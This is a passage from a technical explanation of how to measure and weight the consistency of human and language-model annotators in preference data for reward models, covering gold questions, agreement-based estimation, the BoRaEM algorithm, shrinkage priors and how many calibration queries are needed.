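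A reward model can also turn gold questions into anchors, because it predicts the size of the reward gap in each pair. If developers trained it with β set to 1, an annotator's fitted β measures their consistency relative to the crowd that supplied the training data. Random errors in the predicted gaps tend to make the annotator look noisier than they are, so the pairs should come from topics the model predicts well.

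### Wrong answers and minority views

Suppose a share e of the gold answers are wrong. An annotator with true accuracy p will then appear to have an accuracy of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

This is the formula for lapses with λ = 2e, so the effect of wrong gold answers on 5% of questions is indistinguishable from that of an annotator clicking at random on 10% of them. Wrong gold answers lower measured accuracy most for the most accurate annotators.

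| True accuracy | Apparent accuracy if 5% of gold is wrong | β too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 13% |
| 92% | 87.8% | 19% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 40% |

If the people in *Beyond the Surface* were right whenever they disagreed with the gold judgments, e would be 26%, and a perfect annotator would appear to click at random half the time.

Unlike lapses, wrong gold answers affect all annotators on the same questions. If ten of 20 otherwise accurate annotators fail the same gold question, they are unlikely to have all lapsed on it. An expert should check that question, and if its gold answer is wrong, the company should rescore past answers without it.

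The expert may find that neither answer is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people in the PRISM dataset rated identical content anywhere from the bottom to the top of the scale, and argues that they may have no real preference about routine factual answers or greetings. *BenchPreS* dropped cases on which reasonable people differed, such as whether a distinctive formatting style makes a formal message easier to read or less appropriate. Requiring three people to agree removes only some of these cases. If 80% of people hold one view and 20% the other, three randomly chosen judges will all agree 52% of the time, nearly always on the majority view.

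Gold questions of this kind penalise careful annotators whose preferences are in the minority. Suppose three of ten gold questions depend on whether longer answers are better, and an annotator sincerely prefers short ones. They will score 70% without making a mistake, the same as someone who clicks at random 60% of the time. If the company excludes such annotators, the reward model will learn less about what people like them want. Exclusions can remove a sizeable part of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

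Repeated queries help distinguish dissent from noise. An annotator who fails gold questions and also contradicts themselves on repeats is probably careless. One who fails the same questions in the same way each time either disagrees with the gold answers or has misread the instructions, and the company can ask the annotator which. The company can also restrict gold questions to those that can be answered from the written instructions. Annotators who disagree with the instructions can still follow them, but the gold questions will not measure how consistently they judge matters of taste.

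### When annotators recognise gold

A gold set has to be small, because each answer takes work to establish, so many annotators see the same gold questions. Suppose 1,000 annotators each answer 90 ordinary comparisons and ten questions from a pool of 50 gold ones, and each ordinary comparison goes to three annotators. If 20 annotators compare the questions they saw, about 40 of the 50 gold questions will have reached at least three of them, but probably none of the 30,000 ordinary comparisons will have. Any question that three of them recognise is therefore almost certainly gold.

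Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in and a server that exploit this weakness by letting workers share information. They report that the system still works against various ways of randomising gold questions or generating them by program. Workers who used it spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

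This is reassuring for the data but not for the estimate of β. If workers take extra care on gold questions and get 95% of them right, but get only 88% of equally hard ordinary questions right, the β estimated from gold questions will be nearly 50% too high. Overestimating β also harms a learner more than underestimating it.

Some companies show annotators the gold to train them. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, up to 14 in all. They tried paying per face, paying bonuses, splitting up the task, having workers improve on one another's boxes, and giving workers ongoing feedback on gold questions. Only the feedback improved quality. The best version of it, which combined regular testing with consequences for poor work, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than having no visible gold. They also note earlier evidence that the choice of training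 examples can bias workers' later answers. The heart-failure patients became less consistent after being corrected, so feedback can push β in either direction. A company that uses visible gold for training therefore needs separate, hidden questions to measure β afterwards.

To keep gold hidden, a company can place it at random points in the queue, swap the order of the two options, and retire questions after a limited number of uses. In the example with 1,000 workers, showing each gold question to only three people would take more than 3,300 gold questions instead of 50. Sending some ordinary comparisons to as many workers as the gold costs less, and it prevents workers from identifying gold by how often it appears. The company can also choose the gold afterwards, by having experts settle a random sample of comparisons that annotators have already answered, so that annotators cannot take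 extra care over the gold questions.

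## Estimating temperature from comparisons that annotators share

Gold questions take expert time, and annotators who recognise them may answer more carefully than usual. When several annotators answer the same comparison, a learner can use their agreement with each other instead of their agreement with a known answer, so it doesn't need an expert.

The ratio of two annotators' β is the ratio of their log-odds on a shared pair. If annotator 1 picks A over B 90% of the time and annotator 2 picks A 70% of the time, then

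β₁/β₂ = ln(90/10) / ln(70/30) ≈ 2.20/0.85 ≈ 2.6.

Nobody had to say which option is better. If it is B, both values of β are negative, but their ratio is still 2.6.

Measuring those two percentages directly would require asking each annotator about the same pair dozens of times. Annotators usually see a pair only once, so the learner has to combine evidence from many pairs, and it can observe only how often the annotators agree.

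### Three annotators and no known answers

Let annotator i be right with probability p_i, and define θ_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. If two annotators make mistakes independently, they agree with probability (1 + θ_iθ_j)/2, so their agreement rate determines only the product θ_iθ_j. For example, two annotators agree about 66% of the time if one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, or if both are right 78% of the time.

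A third annotator settles the matter. Let C_ij be twice the agreement rate of annotators i and j, minus one. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use the identity

θ_k² = C_ik C_jk / C_ij,

which holds because the numerator equals θ_iθ_jθ_k² and the denominator equals θ_iθ_j. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 66% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of C are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.24. For annotator 1, θ² = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64, so θ is 0.8 and the annotator is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for annotator 2 and 80% for annotator 3. An earlier scheme, in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), solves for three workers' error rates from how often each two of them disagree.

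The identity needs at least three annotators who do better or worse than chance, and their errors must be independent given the true answer. It also gives only θ², not the sign of θ. To determine the sign, Bonald and Combes assume that the annotators' average θ is positive.

Weak partners make the estimate unstable, because the identity divides by C_ij, which is then close to zero. For each annotator, Bonald and Combes therefore use the two others whose answers correlate most strongly with each other. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) applies the identity to many sources of labels and proves an error bound proportional to 1/θ⁵, where θ is the value for the weakest source, so halving θ multiplies the bound by 32.

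Pairs of unequal difficulty make annotators look more accurate than they are, which also happens with repeated queries. The logistic model avoids this error by giving each pair its own reward gap, but the learner then has to estimate the rewards and every β together.

### Linking annotators and options

Some patterns of overlap leave the accuracies undetermined. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 share comparisons, as do 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, but no other pairs do. Doubling θ for annotators 1 and 3 and halving it for 2 and 4 changes none of the four agreement rates. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* that a connected group of annotators needs a loop of odd length for the accuracies to be determined. The shortest such loop is three annotators who all share comparisons with one another. Sending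 each comparison to at least three annotators creates these loops.

The logistic model also doesn't need triangles, because annotators who compare the same pair face the same reward gap. But the groups of annotators still have to overlap. In this example they don't, because annotators 1 and 2 compare A with B, while 3 and 4 compare C with D.

| Annotator | Picks A over B | Picks C over D |
|---|---|---|
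| 1 | 88% | not asked |
| 2 | 73% | not asked |
| 3 | not asked | 88% |
| 4 | not asked | 73% |

The log-odds are 2 and 1 in each group, so annotator 1 is twice as consistent as annotator 2, and annotator 3 is twice as consistent as annotator 4. We can't infer from the data that annotators 1 and 3 are equally consistent, even though both have log-odds of 2. If C and D differ three times as much in reward as A and B, annotator 3 is a third as consistent as annotator 1.

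One bridging annotator is enough to find out. Suppose annotator 2 also compares C with D and picks C 95% of the time. This annotator's log-odds are 1 on the first pair and 3 on the second, so the second gap is three times as wide. But every comparison between the groups then depends on annotator 2, and any error in those answers shifts the whole second group, so several bridging annotators are safer. A company can also give every annotator the same small block of pairs.

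Comparisons must also connect the options. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states that, in the standard model with β equal to 1 for everyone, the rewards are identifiable once their zero point is fixed, provided that comparisons connect all the options directly or through chains. In the example, annotator 2 connects the two scales, but no one has compared A or B with C or D, so the learner still cannot determine whether A is better than C.

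When each annotator has a separate β, comparisons that connect all the options may not be enough to determine the βs. Suppose one group of annotators compares A, B and C, and another compares C, D and E. C connects all five options, but multiplying every reward gap among C, D and E by a constant and dividing the second group's βs by the same constant leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. If the groups shared two options with different rewards, the gap between those options would fix the ratio of the groups' scales. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, check that comparisons connect all the options before they fit their model. That check would miss two groups joined at a single option, although their theory excludes this case by assuming that every judge may see every pair.

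### One joint algorithm, step by step

BoRaEM, the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, estimates each option's reward r and each annotator's β from overlapping comparisons. The likelihood is the product of σ(β_s(r_w − r_l)) over all comparisons, where annotator s picked option w over option l. Maximising this is awkward because each β multiplies the rewards, but if either the rewards or the β values are fixed, estimating the others is an ordinary logistic regression.

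BoRaEM is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between averaging over hidden variables (the E-step) and refitting the parameters (the M-step).

1. It sets all rewards to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. In the E-step, it calculates x = β_s(r_w − r_l) for each comparison, using the current estimates, and then a weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), which is 1/4 when x is 0. The weight lets it replace the awkward function ln σ(x) with a parabola, x/2 − κx²/2, that has the same slope at the current estimate.
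3. It updates each annotator's β. Let d be the current reward of the option the annotator picked minus that of the one they rejected, so d is negative when the annotator disagrees with the current rewards. The new value is β_s = Σd / (2Σκd²), summed over that annotator's comparisons.
4. It updates the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. In effect, each comparison proposes a reward for an option based on its opponent's, and the option gets a weighted average of the proposals. The weights are β²κ, so annotators with β near zero have almost no influence.
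5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 several times, recentres and rescales the rewards, adjusts every β to compensate, and returns to step 2. It stops when the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

As an example of step 3, suppose an annotator has made ten comparisons, all between options two units apart, and agrees with the current rewards on eight of them. Σd is then 16 − 4 = 12. If β starts at 0.8, x is 1.6 or −1.6, κ is 0.21 either way, and the new β is 0.72. If the rewards stay fixed, the next round gives 0.70 and later rounds approach 0.69, which is the log-odds of agreement, ln(8/2), divided by the gap of 2.

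The published listing puts step 3 before step 4. But when all rewards are zero, every d is zero and the formula for β becomes 0/0, so a working version has to update the rewards first.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each M-step ends near the best solution to that round's simplified problem, with an error that depends on how well any single set of rewards and β values can fit that problem. They also show that the full algorithm never lowers the likelihood and that its estimates converge to a stationary point, which may not be the global maximum.

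Even the theorem about single rounds has conditions that real data cannot meet. It requires rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and β between −1 and 1, so no annotator can be right more than 55% of the time. It also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Without loops, each annotator must compare fewer distinct pairs than there are options, so the total is less than the number of annotators times the number of options. The proof requires many times more comparisons than that. The case for BoRaEM therefore depends on its experimental results.

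### Other methods and their results

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed the same likelihood, calling it the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model (HBTL). The paper's second model, HTCV, assumes normally distributed errors, so the probability of picking the better option is Φ(βΔ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The paper fits both models by gradient ascent on the likelihood, alternating small steps in the rewards and in β. It proves that this converges quickly to the true values, up to sampling error, if the starting point is already close.

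In one of their simulations, nine annotators ranked 20 options with rewards between 0 and 1, each answering about 76 comparisons. Three had a β of 10, and six had a β of 0.25, which made their answers close to random. A model with one β for everyone put 86% of pairs in the right order, and HBTL put 94% in the right order. When all nine annotators had a β of 2.5, the simpler model did slightly better, with 91% to HBTL's 90%, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

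Shejole and colleagues compared these methods on two real datasets with independent answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older, and the true ages are known. In Passage, 624 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT is an older model in which each annotator has a fixed probability of reversing their answer.

| Method | FaceAge pairs in the right order | Passage pairs in the right order |
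|---|---|---|
| One β for everyone | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

HBTL and BoRaEM should give nearly the same rankings, since they fit the same model. BoRaEM was faster on FaceAge, taking 7 seconds to HBTL's 83. Fitting a separate β for each annotator hardly helped on FaceAge, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps.

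The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who clicked at random, always chose one side, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. They raised the spammers' share to 44.4% of all workers. BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the model with one β for all workers got much worse.

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) recovers β ratios without calibration data. In a test where agents use the learned utilities as rewards, the paper reports better results with this method than with one that assumes equal rationality.

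Xu and colleagues apply the logistic model to language models that judge other models' answers. They fix the scale by setting the geometric mean of the judges' β values to 1. The unit then depends on the panel, so adding one very noisy judge raises everyone else's β. In a panel of eight judges, β ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.996 with a separate β for each judge and 0.970 without. In their simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from a model that did not account for differences between judges contained the true scores less often as data accumulated, because they narrowed around biased estimates.

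### When most annotators are wrong

Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a joint fit has two equally good solutions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that starting every β at 1 amounts to assuming that most annotators are trustworthy. BoRaEM's starting value of 0.8 reflects the same assumption.

If 60 of 100 equally consistent annotators misread the instructions and pick the worse answer, the algorithm will probably learn reversed rewards, with a positive β for those 60 and a negative β for the other 40. More answers of the same kind won't expose the error. The spammer experiments don't test this case, because the original workers were always in the majority.

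A few gold questions are enough to choose between the two solutions, because the solutions rank every pair in opposite orders. If the fitted rewards match only one of ten gold answers, the learner should reverse the rewards. Groups that share no comparisons need separate gold questions, since each group's rewards could be reversed independently.

### When annotators share mistakes

Annotators who make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time, but annotators 1 and 2 both tend to fall for confident-sounding answers. Those two agree on 90% of comparisons, instead of the 68% expected from independent errors, while each agrees with annotator 3 on 68%. The identity then gives:

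| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% |

On pairs of equal difficulty, these estimates would make annotators 1 and 2 seem more than three times as consistent as annotator 3. The learner would then give most weight to the two annotators with the shared bias, and more data would make it more confident in the wrong estimates.

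Language models used as annotators share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Those ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

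Some correlation is harmless, because everyone makes more mistakes on close pairs and the logistic model allows for that. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, the average correlation between leading models' errors stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Combining the leading models with weaker ones helped more, raising the effective number of judges on the first dataset from 1.9 to 3.8.

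If every annotator has the same bias, the fitted rewards include that bias and every annotator looks consistent. Xu and colleagues therefore caution that β measures how sharply a judge follows the learned ranking, not whether the judge is correct. In their eight-judge panel, the two models with the highest β were ones that they had identified beforehand as good judges, but both come from one company, Moonshot, so shared habits may have contributed to the result. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that fitted reliabilities correlate strongly with how rarely a judge's preferences form a loop. This is evidence that the fit detects noise, but a judge with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, also produces no loops.

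A correct minority can also look unreliable. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a coding expert and two generalists compare a terse but correct program with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct program 62% of the time and each generalist only 15%. Pooling their answers gives the correct program a 31% chance of winning, and further comparisons only make that result more certain. Separate β values don't help, because the annotators disagree about which program is better. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes, so shared comparisons reduce the need for gold questions but don't eliminate it.

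### When each annotator gives few answers

Even 20 perfectly chosen anchor questions leave a typical error of about a third of β, and Passage has only about 19 comparisons per worker. An annotator whose few answers all match the fitted rewards gets an infinite estimate of β. The problem is worse for options that only one annotator has compared, because the learner estimates their rewards entirely from the answers it is trying to check. In simulations without adversarial workers, Shejole and colleagues found that BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT did worse than methods without a reliability parameter when data were sparse, as with 2,000 comparisons from 500 workers.

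The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a default value. BoRaEM shrinks β towards zero by adding a constant to the denominator in step 3, which is equivalent to a normal prior with mean 0 and, by default, standard deviation 1. This prevents infinite estimates, but it treats an annotator with little data as someone who probably answers at random, whereas shrinking towards the population average would treat them as probably typical.

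The table compares the two for an annotator who picks the better option 80% of the time when the options are two units apart. It assumes that β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population.

| Number of answers | β without shrinkage | Shrunk towards zero | Shrunk towards the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

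After five answers, the shrunk estimate depends mostly on the population average, which is appropriate because one different answer would greatly change the unshrunk estimate. It depends mostly on the annotator's own answers once there are 100 of them. The learner can estimate the population's mean and spread from annotators who have answered many comparisons, after subtracting the part of the spread that comes from sampling error.

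Those annotators may not be typical of people who answer five questions and leave. If many short-lived accounts belong to spammers, shrinking towards the average of long-serving annotators gives each spammer nearly full weight. A company can reduce this risk by estimating a separate average for new accounts from their pooled answers to shared comparisons.

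## How many calibration queries are needed

The number of calibration queries needed depends on their purpose. Five to ten gold questions are usually enough to identify an annotator who clicks at random, but estimating an annotator's β to within 10% takes more than 200.

### Catching random clickers

Suppose a good annotator gets 90% of a company's gold questions right, a random clicker gets 50% right, and the company accepts a 5% chance of misjudging either. It needs 13 questions, with a pass mark of 10, if it fixes the number in advance, and fewer on average if it stops as soon as the answers are clear enough. Abraham Wald introduced the standard method for deciding when to stop, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes in *Sequential probability ratio test*.

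1. The company starts with a ratio of 1.
2. After each right answer it multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, because a good annotator is 1.8 times as likely as a clicker to answer correctly. After each wrong answer it multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.
3. It passes the annotator if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, dismisses them if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise asks another question.

Five right answers in a row raise the ratio to 18.9, which is close enough to the upper limit for the annotator to pass. An annotator who gets the first two questions wrong is dismissed. Wald's formulas give an average of 7.2 questions for a good annotator and 5.2 for a clicker. The formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, but it usually overshoots. The exact averages, calculated over every possible sequence of answers, are 7.7 and 6.4. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with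 the same error rates has a lower average for either kind of annotator.

The test is slowest for annotators whose accuracy falls between the two levels it is meant to distinguish. For an annotator who is right 73% of the time, the ratio does not tend to rise or fall, and the test is about equally likely to reach either verdict.

Trivial questions catch clickers, who answer at random, faster. If a good annotator gets 99% of them right, the company can ask five and dismiss anyone who makes a mistake. A clicker lasts two questions on average and passes 3% of the time, while a good annotator fails 5% of the time. But the rule is harsh on ordinary lapses, since an annotator who answers at random on only 4% of questions will fail 10% of the time.

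Annotators who click at random only occasionally are common and much harder to detect. Suppose the company wants to distinguish an annotator who clicks at random on 5% of questions from one who does so on 20%. On trivial gold questions they score 97.5% and 90%, and by Wald's formulas the test needs an average of about 60 questions for the more careful annotator and 40 for the other. With ordinary comparisons instead of gold questions, the same kind of distinction can take hundreds of expert checks.

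Screening also assumes that annotators divide into good and bad. In the PluriHarms dataset, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that most people answered more consistently than chance, but that inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Any pass mark will therefore have people close to it on both sides, and a short test will sort those people almost arbitrarily.

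### Estimating β

One answer to an anchor comparison carries at most 0.439 units of information about ln β, so after n answers the standard error of ln β is at best

1/√(0.439n).

For small errors, this is also the percentage error in β. For an annotator with β = 2, the table compares questions of ideal difficulty with the earlier design, which divides its questions among gaps of 0.3, 1.2 and 4.8 units.

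| Standard error of β | Ideal questions | Three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 23 |
| 30% | 25 | 63 |
| 20% | 57 | 140 |
| 10% | 228 | 570 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Even with a standard error of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about a third below the estimate to half above it. The formula also understates the error for short tests. With 20 ideal questions, the annotator has an 18% chance of making no mistakes, in which case there is no finite estimate.

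Few learners need to know β to within 10%. In the earlier example, an annotator with β = 1 compared two options one unit apart, and the learner's score improved from 0.69 to 0.58 if it used the answer with the correct β. The learner loses only 3% of that improvement if its β is 20% too high, 20% if it is 50% too high, and 74% if it is twice the true value. So 57 well-chosen questions are plenty for weighting an annotator's answers. The remaining error matters less than an error of a factor of two, which a much shorter test can usually rule out.

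### Ranking two annotators

Suppose one annotator's β is 1.5 times another's, and the learner wants a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. The difference in ln β is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. For the learner to get the order wrong only 5% of the time, this must be 1.645 times the standard error of the difference. No single gap is ideal for both annotators, but one that suits the value midway between them gives about 0.41 units of information per answer from each. The variance of the difference is then about 4.8/n, and the learner needs

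n ≈ 4.8 × (1.645/0.41)² ≈ 80

questions for each annotator. If one β is twice the other, about 30 each will do, and if it is only 1.2 times the other, the number rises to about 370. Ranking a whole team precisely is therefore expensive, because annotators in the middle of the team will often have similar values of β.

### What a prior saves

The learner usually knows something about an annotator before asking anything, because it has seen other annotators. Suppose ln β varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of them are between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical value. A prior with that spread carries 1/0.5² = 4 units of information, as much as 4/0.439 ≈ 9 ideal questions. With n questions as well, the standard error becomes

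1/√(4 + 0.439n).

Reaching 20% now takes 48 questions instead of 57. The reduction is always nine questions, so it matters a great deal for an annotator who answers ten questions but hardly at all for one who answers 200.

The prior is worth more when annotators are more alike. If ln β has a standard deviation of 0.3 across annotators, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the prior is worth 25 questions, but if the standard deviation is 1, it is worth only two. Information about the annotator can make the prior more precise. Liu and colleagues' survey describes models that predict β from characteristics such as demographic data. If these models explained half the variance in ln β, a prior worth nine questions would be worth 18.

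### Dividing a fixed budget

An annotator has limited time, so every calibration query replaces a question about the reward. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best split between calibration queries and other questions in a different setting, where workers estimate numbers such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are control items with true values known to the researcher and the rest are target items whose values the researcher wants to estimate.

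In the simplest model, every worker has a bias. Worker j's answer about item i is

x_ij = μ_i + b_j + noise,

where μ_i is the true value, b_j is the bias and the noise has variance σ². Two-stage estimation first averages a worker's errors on the control items, which gives an estimate of the bias with variance σ²/k. It then subtracts this estimate from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers of the r workers who saw each target item. Each corrected answer has variance σ² + σ²/k, so the average has a mean squared error of

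(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

More control items shrink the bracket but leave fewer answers about the targets, because r is proportional to ℓ − k. The best k minimises (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = ℓ, and so

k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1 ≈ √ℓ.

A worker who answers 100 items should get nine control items. Five would raise the error by only 3% and 20 by only 7%, but a single control item would raise it by 65%.

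If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the bracket becomes 1 + a/k for some constant a, and the best k is about √(aℓ). Liu and colleagues derive this for large numbers of control items and of workers per target. The table gives the results for ℓ = 100.

| Workers differ in | a | √(aℓ) | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Noise | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Both | 3 | 17 | 15 |

Calibration effectively uses up about two answers per control item. If each worker gives ℓ answers and the researcher chooses the best number of control items, k, the error is the same as if the researcher had known every worker's bias and noise in advance but had only ℓ − 2k answers from each. In the simplest model with ℓ = 100, nine of each worker's answers go to control items, and the imperfect bias estimates increase the error as much as losing another nine answers would.

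Joint estimation fits the biases and the target values together, so comparing workers' answers on the targets also helps estimate their biases. It needs far fewer control items, about ℓ/√n for n targets. With ℓ = 100 and n = 2,500, that is two. As n grows, the number falls to one. This last item is needed only to fix the zero point, because adding a constant to every value and subtracting it from every bias would leave the answers unchanged. The derivation assumes random assignment and as many workers as targets. Joint estimation does worse if the workers fall into groups that share few items.

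Liu and colleagues tested these rules on two datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, with bookmakers' figures used as the true values. The best number of control items was close to the theoretical prediction for football. It was higher than predicted for prices, but using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly.

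The two crowds also benefited from different corrections. Every student tended to guess prices too low, so correcting for bias helped much more than allowing for different levels of noise. The football forecasters had no systematic bias but differed in their noise, so allowing for those differences worked better. A model with both corrections did best when each worker answered many items, but it could overfit when they answered few.

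Joint estimation performed poorly when the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated workers who had biases, then fitted a model that assumed they had none. Two-stage estimation still needed about the predicted number of control items. Joint estimation needed almost half the budget as control items and was still less accurate. It treats the workers' agreement on targets as evidence, so a bias that most of them share looks like the truth. The same problem can arise in reward learners that fit every β and the reward together when annotators share mistakes.

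### From numerical estimates to comparisons

These results concern numerical estimates, not choices between two options. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, one reviewer asked about discrete answers. The authors replied that two-stage estimation needs a number of control items proportional to √ℓ there too, but did not give the constant. The reviewer also objected that the analysis gives every worker the same number of tasks, while in practice most crowd workers complete only a few and some complete many. The authors expected their results to extend to that case.

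The square root should carry over to comparisons because the harm from not knowing an annotator's β falls in proportion to 1/k, while the calibration effort rises in proportion to k. For comparisons too, a joint fit needs outside information mainly for what the answers cannot determine, which in the logistic model is the scale and sign of the rewards.

The constant a is different for comparisons because they provide less information about noise than numerical answers do. If the true value is known, one numerical answer carries 2 units of information about the logarithm of an annotator's noise level, while an ideal anchor comparison carries 0.439, so one numerical answer is worth about 4.6 anchors. However, β also matters less when the learner combines the answers. For a pair of options close to a tie, the learner should weight each annotator's answer by β. With k anchors per annotator, errors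 in those weights raise the variance of the estimated reward gap by a fraction of about 1/(0.439k), or 2.3/k. So a is about 2.3, and an annotator who answers 100 comparisons should get about 13 anchors.

With only 13 anchors, nearly a third of annotators would make no mistakes, so the learner has to use a prior. The prior also reduces the number of anchors needed. If ln β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, the same calculation gives about six anchors, and the variance is only about 4% lower than with no anchors and equal weights for everyone. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives about 12 anchors, which halve the variance. This rough calculation assumes many annotators per pair and anchors of ideal difficulty, but it suggests that measuring β is hardly worth the effort when annotators are fairly similar.

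### Testing as the work goes on

Companies rarely calculate how many gold questions to use. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that they typically make 10% to 30% of every worker's questions gold. Three research teams collecting data for the same language task used 13%, 20% and 30%, and dismissed workers below 67%, 80% and 85% accuracy. None explained how it chose those figures.

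The best share of control items depends on how many questions a worker answers. Under the rule for workers who differ in noise, it is about 23% for a worker who answers 20 questions, 12% for one who answers 100 and 4% for one who answers 1,000. But a company does not know in advance when a worker will leave, and an early test cannot show whether the worker will become careless later.

Bragg and colleagues built a program that decides after every answer whether to test the worker with a gold question, give them real work, or replace them. It assumes that workers are either skilled or unskilled, and that any worker may start answering at random at any point. The program has no direct measure of a worker's class or whether they have lapsed, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it after every test. It gains one point for each right answer to a real question and loses points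 for each wrong one. If the target is at least 75% accuracy, the penalty is three points, so that the program gains nothing on average from a worker who is exactly 75% accurate.

In simulations, skilled workers averaged 90% accuracy and unskilled workers 60%, and each had a 1% chance of lapsing after every question. The program learned to test new workers several times, then include about one gold question in six. When a worker answered a gold question wrong, it asked more gold questions. If workers never lapsed, the best policy did all its testing at the start.

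They then replayed answers from real workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia articles, with a target accuracy of 85%. They mainly compared the adaptive program with a fixed test of seven gold questions that dismissed anyone who made more than one mistake. That test passes 6% of random clickers and dismisses 15% of workers who are 90% accurate. On one dataset, the adaptive program earned 111% more points and raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90.8%, although it collected 8% fewer answers. On another, it earned 35% more points. On the third, where few workers met the target, every policy lost points, but the adaptive one lost about a third as many.

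The gains were largest on the dataset where some inaccurate workers answered many questions. On the other two datasets, most inaccurate workers left early without being dismissed. Early tests also reduce rework. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) note in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* that platforms typically discard all of a dismissed worker's work, which other workers then have to redo.

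Bragg and colleagues found that adding more classes of worker brought little gain and needed more data. Two classes may therefore be enough to decide whom to dismiss, even though real accuracy varies continuously. But two classes are too coarse for estimating β. Bragg and colleagues also limit their method to questions with objective answers.

The number of test questions a company needs also depends on how it pays annotators. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare the company's payoff with what it would get if it could observe an annotator's effort directly. If the company pays a fixed bonus for passing a test of n questions, the shortfall shrinks at the same slow rate as the variance of the bonus test described earlier. If pay rises in proportion to the score, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, which they prove is the best possible rate. Going from 10 questions to 100 then cuts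 the shortfall by a factor of ten.

### Without known answers

A company with no gold questions has to estimate accuracy from agreement, which takes more comparisons. Bonald and Combes prove a lower bound that applies to any method. To estimate every annotator's θ (twice their accuracy, minus one) to within ε, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to

1/(α²a⁴ε²),

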